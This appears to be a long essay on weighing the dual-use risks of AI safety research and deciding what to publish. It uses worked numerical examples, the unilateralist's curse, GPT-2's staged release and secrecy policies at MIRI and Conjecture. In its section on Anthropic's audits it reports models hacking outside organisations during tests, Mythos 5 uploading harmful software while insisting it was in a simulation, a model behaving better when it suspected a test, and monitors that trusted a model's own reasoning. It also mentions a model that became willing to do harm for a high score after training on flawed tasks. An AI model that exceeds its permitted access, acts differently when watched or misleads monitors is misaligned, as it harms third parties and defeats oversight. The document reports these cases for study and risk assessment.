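These cases are good evidence that people use alignment methods for censorship, but weaker evidence that alignment research made that censorship possible. Governments controlled newspapers and search engines long before these methods existed, and they can ban a foreign model. When Elon Musk wanted his company's model, Grok, to reflect his political views, new written instructions were apparently enough.

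Some of the changes to Grok had the side effect of making it praise Hitler. A method that changed one of a model's opinions without affecting anything else would be useful to a safety team, but it would also help a propagandist avoid such side effects.

Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment data and policies, at least to independent auditors. They also want tests that detect censorship from outside, and enough competing models for users to have a choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over a model. They see robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, as the best candidate.

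Robustness has a drawback if the model already serves a censor. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that ways around a model's safeguards help protect freedom, like the software people use to get past internet censorship. Making the model robust would remove that protection. So robustness helps most when the people who set the model's limits are trustworthy.

Neither pair calls for an end to alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a method that increases misuse may still be worth using if it reduces the risk of a takeover by more. Ball and Hackemann point to reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, the help criminals could get from models without safeguards, and the growing damage a misaligned system could do as it acts more independently. Both pairs want researchers to assess dual use in their own papers.

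A team can test part of this risk before publishing by trying its method on a harmful use. Suppose a new filter blocks 95% of requests for poison recipes. The team retrains it to block criticism of a fictional mayor, and it blocks 94%, while an ordinary keyword list blocks 60% with as many false alarms. The method would then give a censor a much better tool than the keyword lists already available. If it did no better than the list, the team would have less to worry about.

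The team should also find out who could use the method. Anyone can type a prompt, but changing a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself. Fewer people have that access, but they include the most powerful ones and anyone who downloads an open model.

### Just safe enough to release

Suppose a developer will release a system if its risk of causing a catastrophe is below 10%, while society would accept only 1%. The developer may tolerate more risk because it keeps the profits and would bear little of the damage. Its new system has a 15% risk, so the developer holds it back. Safety researchers then cut the risk to 8%, and the developer releases it. The research nearly halved the system's risk, but society now faces an 8% risk from it instead of none.

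Whether research like this does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If 1% is the highest risk society would accept for a release, the benefits of the release are worth one percentage point of risk. A release at 8% risk is then worth 1 − 8 = −7, compared with 0 for no release.

| Case | Without the research | With the research | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's limit is 10% | No release: 0 | Release at 8%: −7 | −7 |
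| The developer would release anyway | Release at 15%: −14 | Release at 8%: −7 | +7 |
| The research cuts the risk to 0.5% | No release: 0 | Release at 0.5%: +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A law sets the limit at 1% | No release: 0 | No release: 0 | 0 |

A team that isn't sure what the developer would do can calculate the break-even point. If the chance of a release at 15% is *p*, the expected value without the research is −14*p*. The research does good on average if *p* is above 50%. At 30%, the expected value is −4.2 without the research and −7 with it, so the research makes things worse by 2.8.

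Cutting the risk to 0.5% is clearly good only if the developer doesn't release the system before then. Steady progress takes the risk through the range between 10% and 1%, where the developer would release the system but society would rather it didn't. The damage is smaller if the researchers get through that range quickly. If the 8% risk is spread evenly over ten years of use and they remove nearly all the remaining risk after one year, society bears a little over 0.8 percentage points of risk. But the fix has to reach systems already in use, and a developer can't ensure that once people have downloaded a model.

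### Problems that hold back a release

The developer in the example knows the true risk, but real developers mostly react to the problems they can see. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving problems company leaders and politicians already understand may do more harm than good, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand. For example, a household robot that often breaks crockery won't sell. Once researchers have fixed that, it may sell well even if it has a rarer and much worse fault.

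Dai therefore thinks making a hidden problem obvious is almost as good as solving it. One of Dai's examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is that advanced AI may favour attackers over defenders, which would make building better defences less useful than people hope.

Readers doubted that leaders hold back systems because of visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Musk's AI company about a week after Grok praised Hitler. If developers release systems anyway, fixing visible faults is useful and doesn't hasten their release. Dai also anticipates a reply, based on Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may need to solve the visible problems first to learn how to solve the hidden ones.

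In June 2026, safety work made a product more widely available. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

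Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that its safeguards had made the risk comparable to that of models already in use, and that the government's standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government and Anthropic had different limits on acceptable risk, but that doesn't prove the release was too risky. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also supports giving government the legal power to block unsafe releases, which would remove that difference if the legal limit matched what society would accept.

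Before starting work, a team can look at the developer's record. If the developer has released earlier systems with the same fault, it would probably release the next one even without a repair, so a repair is likely to help. The risk that a repair does harm is greater if the developer has said it is delaying release because of the fault, other serious problems remain, and no law limits the danger from them.

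### When a good test replaces a better precaution

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also mention the danger that a method which works, but not reliably enough, will make people careless. The harm depends on which precautions they drop. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 models have a dangerous fault. An audit catches 12 of the 20, and the developer doesn't use those 12. Isolating the models from the internet would prevent damage from nine out of ten faulty ones.

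| Precaution | Faulty models in use | Cases of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 20 | 2 |
| Audit only | 8 | 8 |
| Audit and isolation | 8 | 0.8 |

The audit is useful, but a developer who trusts it enough to give up isolation ends up with four times as much damage.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated as very low, but not fully negligible, the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR published an independent review. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed alignment audits among its precautions and again rated the risk very low. According to a news report by Upstox, the model behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, but Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems.

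An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test in January. In April, Anthropic rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. It didn't discover the break-in until August.

Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. The earliest had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either, PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

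In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library that programmers use worldwide. It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, it usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

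Anthropic had relied on its audits to reveal serious misalignment, and they missed it. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that couldn't be solved by permitted means and had some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. The audits didn't cause the break-ins, which happened in misconfigured tests before release, and the break-ins don't refute a rating about catastrophes.

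The first investigation was also too reassuring. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted the models' account too much. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the January case. A later search of about 481 million found no others as severe. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

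After pausing some tests and training, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It asked outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, state the limits in the model's instructions and monitor the model live. It also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, and added to its audits exercises like the one that had gone wrong. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This improvement is uncertain, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

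A safeguard can also pass its tests and still give false assurance because it isn't switched on everywhere. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they didn't cover chats with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing how well a filter blocks dangerous requests can't reveal that gap.

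### Checking a test before people rely on it

A team can estimate how much its test misses by planting faults. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating, and the model became willing to do harm for a high score. If auditors who didn't know about the training caught only six of ten such models, a pass would not prove that a model is safe. Even catching all ten would be weak evidence that the auditors could find kinds of fault the team hadn't thought to plant.

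The team should also ask which precaution its result might replace. False assurance is more likely if a developer plans to use a passing result to justify removing a filter or ending human review, and less likely if the other safeguards will stay regardless of the result.

It also helps to state a method's limits clearly in the write-up. In its summary of Chen and colleagues' work on automated alignment research, Anthropic notes that the audits are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last through long further training. A developer who reads this knows which test to run before relying on the method.

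## Deciding what to publish, and who decides

A write-up that states a method's limits helps only the people who have access to it. Researchers can choose who gets access, and they have more options than publishing everything or nothing.

### From no project to open release

A team can decline to do the work, keep the result to itself or share it with named people. It can publish its findings but hold back the code and data. It can also release a system in stages, watching for misuse before each step, or release everything at once.

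| Choice | Who can check the work | Credit for the team | Progress elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't do the work | Nobody | None | No change |
| Keep it in the team | Close colleagues | Only inside the organisation | Others may repeat the work |
| Share it with named people | Those people | Among those people | A few groups can build on it |
| Publish findings without code or data | Anyone can check the reasoning, but few can check the results | Full, if readers believe it | Others must rebuild the tools |
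| Release in stages | Partners first, then everyone | Full | Outsiders wait weeks or months |
| Release openly | Everyone | Full | Fastest, for attackers too |

It is easy to underestimate how much checking is lost when work isn't published. If each reader has a 2% chance of noticing a particular mistake, five colleagues together have about a 10% chance of catching it, while 200 readers have about a 98% chance. Not publishing also means losing credit, which mostly hurts junior researchers, who may have nothing to show their next employer for a year's work.

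A team can also decide separately whether to publish each part of a project. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that insights, code, trained networks and easy-to-use tools help different people. Code matters most to less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A trained network matters most to people who can't afford to train their own.

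### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so harmful actions happen too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

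Suppose five teams have each found the same way to bypass a safeguard, and publishing the method would do one unit of harm, so the true value of publishing is −1. The teams don't know this value, so each estimates it with a random error that is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team publishes if its estimate is above zero.

That happens only if the team's error is greater than +1, which has a 16% chance. All five hold back with a chance of 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

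1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With two teams the chance is 29%, and with ten it is 82%. The chance rises because the decision depends on the highest estimate, even though no team in this example is selfish or reckless and their estimates are right on average.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do that.

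The teams can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If their estimates are +0.3, −0.8, −1.1, −1.3 and −1.6, the optimistic team learns that the average is −0.9 and will probably reconsider. But teams may not know who else has the result, and telling the others may spread the dangerous information.

A team that can't talk to the others can still account for them when deciding whether to publish. Its decision makes a difference only if every other team would hold back, so it assumes that its estimate is the most optimistic in the group and requires a higher estimated value before publishing. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in teams' estimates do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two teams and 1 for four.

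Under the last remedy, people keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

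The table shows several rules applied to the five teams, first for the harmful result and then for a different result that would do one unit of good.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a result worth −1 | Chance of releasing a result worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any team can publish | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each team waits for an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One team, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
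| The teams take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The teams average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any team can block release | Under 1% | 42% |

Voting works very well here, but only because the teams make independent errors. Researchers who trained together and read the same arguments may all make the same mistake. If the five teams always erred together, the harmful result would have a 16% chance of release whether they voted or each decided alone.

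It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among teams that have built a tool for breaking safeguards leaves out everyone who decided not to build one, so it may favour release. It also leaves out the people who would suffer if the tool were misused.

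### When anyone can block

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If all five teams must agree, a result that would do good has a 58% chance of staying secret, because the most pessimistic team now decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

A research organisation can create the same problem by adding reviewers. If the heads of research, security, policy, law and communications can each stop a paper, the organisation will hold back many papers that most of them would have published. One rule proposed on an online forum went further and asked people not to share information that others considered hazardous, even if they themselves disagreed. A reader objected that this would stop him from discussing a colleague's research if a third person was worried about it.

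Another objection is that many advances began with people who defied the opinion of their time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember such rebels' successes better than their failures, and that people without access might have voted for the leak. They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have moved them closer to the right balance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject the principle.

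How much the curse matters depends on how often results are harmful. If nine in ten results are worth +1 and the tenth −1, letting any team publish yields about 0.84 units per result on average, a majority vote yields 0.87, and letting any team block publication yields only 0.38. For ordinary research, then, a vote is only slightly better than letting any team publish, and a veto is much worse. Group decisions are more useful for the few results that a team already suspects could do serious damage.

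### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

A team also needs a way to estimate whether release would do good or harm. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse it with how much it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

They ask which attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and which could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it, a group they describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". They also ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

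In a hypothetical example of how these factors interact, 50 of 1,000 potential attackers would find a weakness themselves, another 200 could exploit it after reading a paper, and the other 750 would need a ready-made tool. If nobody publishes, the weakness goes unfixed for a year, so those 50 attackers have 52 weeks each, or 2,600 attacker-weeks in total.

| What the team does | Time until a complete fix | Attacker-weeks in the year |
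|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | None within the year | 2,600 |
| Publishes a paper | 3 weeks | 750 |
| Publishes a paper and an easy tool | 3 weeks | 3,000 |
| Publishes a paper | None within the year | 13,000 |
| Warns the developer, then publishes after the fix | 3 weeks | 150 |

Publishing the paper reduces attacks if the fix takes less than about ten weeks. Adding the tool makes publication harmful even with a quick fix. Warning the software's maker privately works best, which is why computer security researchers usually do so before telling the public.

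According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI researchers borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security, where fixes are often quick and spread automatically. Many misuses of AI are harder to fix because they exploit human habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. A software update can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

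Software that detects AI-generated content may not solve the problem either. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they removed the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Checking every telephone call for artificial speech would also require monitoring private conversations and would raise many false alarms.

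Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of science, so a paper could increase misuse somewhat and still be worth publishing. Their argument also applies better to some kinds of AI research than to others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can block a newly discovered trick for everyone at once, much as it would fix a website, but it can't do that for a model that people have downloaded.

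Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They don't accept the familiar argument for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. A team that knows of a rival with the same result could start by asking the rival to wait too.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried a middle course in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation or abuse, so it released four versions of increasing size over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and then the full model with about 1.5 billion.

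Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure connection. Each studied a different problem, such as how extremists might use the model or how easily its text fooled readers. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They also watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no clear sign that anyone was carrying it out at scale. These people seemed to know little about the technology, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the first release had attracted them, so announcing that a model was too dangerous to release may have created an attention hazard.

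The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove the delay worked. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Solaiman and colleagues also admit they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

Outsiders limited what the delay in releasing GPT-2 could achieve. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy of the model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish a copy, partly to show how easy it was to make. A similar model therefore came out despite the first student's decision, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

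OpenAI also found that restricted sharing takes a lot of work, because each partnership required detailed legal negotiation. Every extra partner increased the risk of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once for access to several models. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how close others were to copying GPT-2, so it didn't know how much time it would gain by delaying release. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommend that AI organisations communicate better before publication.

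Some later staged releases have failed sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Twelve days later, someone leaked the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Substantial research on a system's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so such an early leak leaves almost no time for it.

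### Deciding who gets access

Some results are too dangerous to post online but useful enough that they shouldn't be kept secret. Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot orders for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often missed them. The team worked with the software's suppliers on a fix before publishing.

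Anyone can read the paper, but the researchers put the sensitive data and code under tiered access, with stricter vetting for more hazardous material. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, handles the requests, so other specialists can check the work without the researchers having to choose them. This works here because relatively few people need the data, and most of them work for verifiable organisations. Tiered access would be harder to run for a training method that thousands of students wanted to try.

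The developer of an AI model usually decides who gets early access, so testers may worry that they will lose access if they write an unflattering report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to make these decisions. A board could also include people whom a developer would overlook, but its members would need enough technical knowledge to judge the risks.

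Some interpretability researchers want a similar arrangement for ideas. Nate Soares would like a network, spanning several organisations, whose members share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Lucius Bushnaq suggests setting up such agreements early, even if they rest only on honour, because researchers may not have time to build trust later. These promises would be hard to enforce, since researchers who change jobs would still remember what they had learned.

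### Secrecy by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, tried a much stricter policy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy broke with the custom of posting AI papers freely online, and Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described it as the most extreme reaction to potentially dangerous research that Axios reporters had seen.

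MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make advanced AI easier to understand and direct. Soares compared two kinds of insight it might find. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so users know how large the rounding errors could be, but it doesn't speed up calculations. An insight like that would be safe to spread, but probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind MIRI would find.

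He also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effects on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get feedback from outsiders, and convince donors that its work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. MIRI thought these drawbacks would be substantial, but that faster research would more than make up for them.

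Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI had published some other work, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, but still kept most of its research private.

This outcome doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, because the project was ambitious and most ambitious theories fail even when they are developed openly. But Soares couldn't tell whether the problem lay in the theory, in how MIRI had pursued it or in the difficulty of the subject, and outside critics might have helped him find out. Outsiders also can't judge whether the policy prevented any harm, because they don't know what MIRI withheld.

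The damage to donors' trust lasted longer. When MIRI sought donations in 2025, a reader on an online forum asked for a list of its recent projects and spending, including at least the hours spent on any secret ones. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy, and that MIRI published no complete list mainly because it wanted to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. A donor who can't see the work can't check which explanation is right.

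### Review within companies

Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted a policy in 2022 that restricts information even among its own staff. Its *Information Hazard Policy* tells employees to share secrets only with people who need to know. They may tell colleagues that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more about it. Ideally, people who don't need to know won't even find out how many such projects there are. But if someone asks directly, employees should admit that they are following a policy that hides things, and explain why.

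Conjecture published the policy because, despite many online discussions of information hazards, few people had written rules an organisation could follow. One reader complained that it covers procedure in detail but offers little help in recognising a hazard beyond a short list of examples. The reader thought it seemed to leave the rest to project leads and a coordinator. The hardest judgement would then fall to people who may want to publish their own work, although a coordinator from outside the project could provide some check.

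Anthropic has described a more flexible approach in a statement quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* The company says it considers no research area "blanket safe to publish" and weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, with a formal review for difficult cases. This avoids a blanket rule, but outsiders can't see how the reviewers reach their decisions.

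In 2026, how openly groups share their work varies with the kind of information. METR keeps details of unreleased models within small teams but publishes many of its methods. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners but released Fable 5, which has heavier safeguards, to everyone. Chen and colleagues published the code for their automated safety researchers without restriction.

The outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face had private access and published their findings. The public learned much more than it would have if OpenAI had investigated alone, but OpenAI still controlled who got access and for how long.

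### The case against secrecy

Secrecy makes it harder to hold AI companies to account. Shevlane and Dafoe, who take the risk of misuse seriously, note that openness lets outsiders see what research a company is doing and judge whether it is safe and ethical.

When experts say that a risk is serious but that they can't explain why, people who can't see the evidence must either defer to them or ignore them. Junior researchers will mostly defer, so a mistake by a few senior people can spread through a whole field. Sharing only with named people also favours researchers who are already well connected.

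Secrecy can also waste effort. As MIRI acknowledged, the longer a team holds back a result, the more likely someone else is to spend months rediscovering it. Deciding whether to publish takes time too. A forum commenter recalled that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose one mathematical result, on how to assign sensible probabilities to statements not yet proved. The result turned out to have little practical use for people building AI systems.

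A leak can be worse than an orderly release. In the example with 1,000 potential attackers, a leak to the 200 who could use the paper would leave 250 people able to exploit the weakness while the developer still didn't know it existed. A team that keeps a weakness secret should therefore still warn whoever can fix it.

The main reply is that a team that delays publication can still publish later, but publication can't be undone. This justifies a short delay while someone checks a worrying result, since waiting a few weeks usually does little harm. It is a weaker reason for keeping results secret indefinitely, because more checking and progress are lost the longer the secrecy lasts. Setting a fixed date to review the decision would stop a temporary delay from becoming permanent through neglect.

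### Work too risky to publish

Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, two of the researchers who commented on publishing interpretability research, think the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. Casper argues that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it, because others may misuse or copy it. Nanda argues that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher could probably have chosen another project with a clearer benefit.

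Their advice depends on how likely a dangerous result is and how well the team can keep it secret. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of producing a harmless finding, worth +5 if published, and a 20% chance of producing a dangerous one, worth −30 if it gets out. If the team publishes whatever it finds, the project's expected value is 4 − 6 = −2. If the team withholds the dangerous finding but has a one in three chance of leaking it, the expected value is 4 − 2 = +2, which makes the project worthwhile.

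If the two chances were reversed, making the dangerous finding 80% likely, the expected value would be 1 − 8 = −7, even with the same precautions. Casper and Nanda's advice fits projects like this one, where success usually means finding something the team would have to hide.

Some research, however, can do good without being published. If testers discover that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, the finding may be far too dangerous to publish in full, but they need to tell only the people who can add safeguards or stop the release. The advice not to begin applies best to work whose benefits depend on many other researchers reading it.

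Nanda concedes that researchers often can't tell beforehand what they will find. But he thinks newcomers worry far too much about accidentally advancing capabilities, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research of any kind. Casper thinks people who knowingly take on risky work should first give up any chance of profiting from it, which would rule out many employees who own shares in an AI company.

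## Carrying out an assessment, worked through on one project

Casper and Nanda's advice to choose projects carefully is useful only to a team that can judge a project before starting it. One way to do that has eight steps:

1. State the baseline.
2. List the ways the project could do harm.
3. For each one, write down the chain of events, a rough probability and a size.
4. Look for a harm that is unlikely but very large.
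5. Change the design to reduce the harms, and estimate them again.
6. Ask someone with no stake in the project to check the estimates.
7. Set conditions for stopping.
8. Decide.

Suppose a team of four wants to spend a year building an open benchmark of 60 machine-learning research tasks, each of which would take a skilled researcher two to five days. In one task, an AI agent has to find a training method that makes a small language model better at arithmetic. If agents start succeeding at most of the tasks, the team wants to warn governments and developers that AI systems may soon do AI research by themselves. The team plans to publish the tasks, the grading programs and the tools its agents use, and to keep a public ranking of models. The numbers in this example are invented.

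### Baseline and benefit

Without the project, people would still learn something about automated research. Public tests such as RE-Bench already compare agents with human experts on AI research tasks, and company heads such as Amodei have described how AI systems help build their successors. The team also expects another group to publish multi-day tasks within about 18 months. Only effects beyond this baseline count for or against the project.

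To compare different effects, the team measures them all in one unit, the harm of bringing powerful AI forward by one day. It thinks there is a 5% chance that alarming scores will lead a government or developer to adopt an important safeguard sooner, and it would accept 40 days of acceleration in return for that earlier adoption. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 40 = 2 units.

### Chains of events

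Writing each harm as a chain of events shows where an estimate could be wrong. Developers gain from training on the tasks only if they download them, find something in them they can't already buy, use it to train their best models, and the resulting skill carries over to other research. The team puts the chance of all this at 30% and the gain at four days, a quarter of which would remain after allowing for rediscovery. By the acceleration formula, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.3 units.

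An accident or false assurance could do harm without acceleration. Agents need papers and software for their research, so the original plan gives them internet access for days at a time, and one of them might break into someone else's computers. The agents might also do badly only because the team gave them poor tools. A developer could then take the low scores as proof that its model can't do research unaided, and drop a safeguard. The team judges either outcome to be as bad as 20 days of acceleration.

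In the rare large case, the spillover would come from the grading programs. Open-ended research is hard to grade automatically, and a developer that could do it reliably could generate thousands of new tasks and train models on them. This is a specific reason to allow for a large spillover, and the team estimates a 2% chance of a 100-day gain, half of which would remain after rediscovery.

| Effect | Original design | Revised design |
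|---|---|---|
| A warning brings a safeguard forward | +2.00 (5% × 40) | +1.60 (4% × 40) |
| Developers train on the tasks | −0.30 (30% × 4 × 0.25) | −0.05 (5% × 4 × 0.25) |
| Scores attract investment or start a race | −0.25 (10% × 5 × 0.5) | −0.10 (4% × 5 × 0.5) |
| Developers copy the agents' tools | −0.10 (20% × 2 × 0.25) | −0.02 (4% × 2 × 0.25) |
| The grading method leads to a large gain | −1.00 (2% × 100 × 0.5) | −0.15 (0.3% × 100 × 0.5) |
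| An agent damages outside systems | −0.40 (2% × 20) | −0.04 (0.2% × 20) |
| Low scores give false assurance | −0.60 (3% × 20) | −0.80 (4% × 20) |
| The team gives up other useful work | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | **−0.85** | **+0.24** |

The original design does more harm than good on these estimates. Without the rare case, the result would be +0.15, so a team that considered only the obvious harms would have gone ahead. Someone who sees no harm in faster progress would leave out all four rows about acceleration and get +0.80.

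### Changing the design

In the revised design, the team publishes five example tasks and keeps the other 55 private, along with the grading programs and the agents' tools. The agents work on isolated machines that hold a fixed collection of papers and software and can connect only to the model under test. A government testing institute and the developers see the results first. The team publishes them three months later, without a ranking.

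Even with these changes, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can see every task the team sends. The team therefore needs the developer to promise to delete the records, and it still assumes a 5% chance that someone trains on them. Keeping the tasks private also means fewer outsiders can find mistakes in them, which makes false assurance more likely, and a quiet release is less likely to persuade anyone to act.

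Nobody could know these figures to two decimal places. The comparison between the designs is more reliable than either total, because both totals depend on many of the same guesses.

The team can also check which guesses matter. The revised design's total falls to −0.56 if the chance of false assurance is really 8%, or if the chance of a useful warning is only 2%. Doubling any other single harm estimate leaves the total above zero. So the team should put its remaining effort into those two estimates, and needn't work out exactly how much a developer would learn from its tasks.

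### Asking someone else

A good reviewer has nothing to gain from the project and writes down her own estimates before she sees the team's, since she might otherwise stay close to them. Suppose she agrees about the harms but puts the chance of a useful warning at 2.5%, because she has seen governments ignore similar charts. The total is then −0.36.

Asking reviewers for numbers has some precedent. In *Predicting Progress*, the Federation of American Scientists describes a pilot it ran with the forecasting platform Metaculus to test expected utility as a way to assess science proposals. The pilot responded to complaints that federal agencies are biased against risky research. In that debate, though, "risky" means that a proposal may fail, so a safety team would also have to ask whether it could do harm.

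The team and its reviewer can make progress by asking what their disagreement depends on. Suppose both think the chance of a useful warning is 7% if a testing institute agrees in advance how it would respond to a high score, and 1% if none does. The team thinks it has a 50% chance of finding such an institute, so its average is 4%. The reviewer puts that chance at 25%, so her average is 2.5%.

The team can find out who is right by running a six-week pilot with five tasks while it looks for a partner. With a partner, the full project is worth 2.8 − 1.36 = +1.44. Without one, the team stops and loses about 0.02 units of other work. The pilot is worth about +0.7 by the team's estimate and +0.3 by the reviewer's, so both can support it.

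A partner that acts on high scores may also relax when scores are low. But this would cancel the gain only if it raised the chance of false assurance from 4% to about 11%.

### Stopping and deciding

Conditions for stopping are easier to set before the team has a year's work to defend. The team will end the project if it has no partner after six weeks. If an agent reaches any computer it shouldn't, the team will halt every test until someone outside the project has established how it happened. If the private tasks leak, or another group publishes a similar benchmark, the team will repeat the assessment, because the risks or the baseline will have changed.

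On these numbers, the team should reject the original design and run the pilot. It shouldn't commit itself to the full benchmark yet.

### What funders and programmes do

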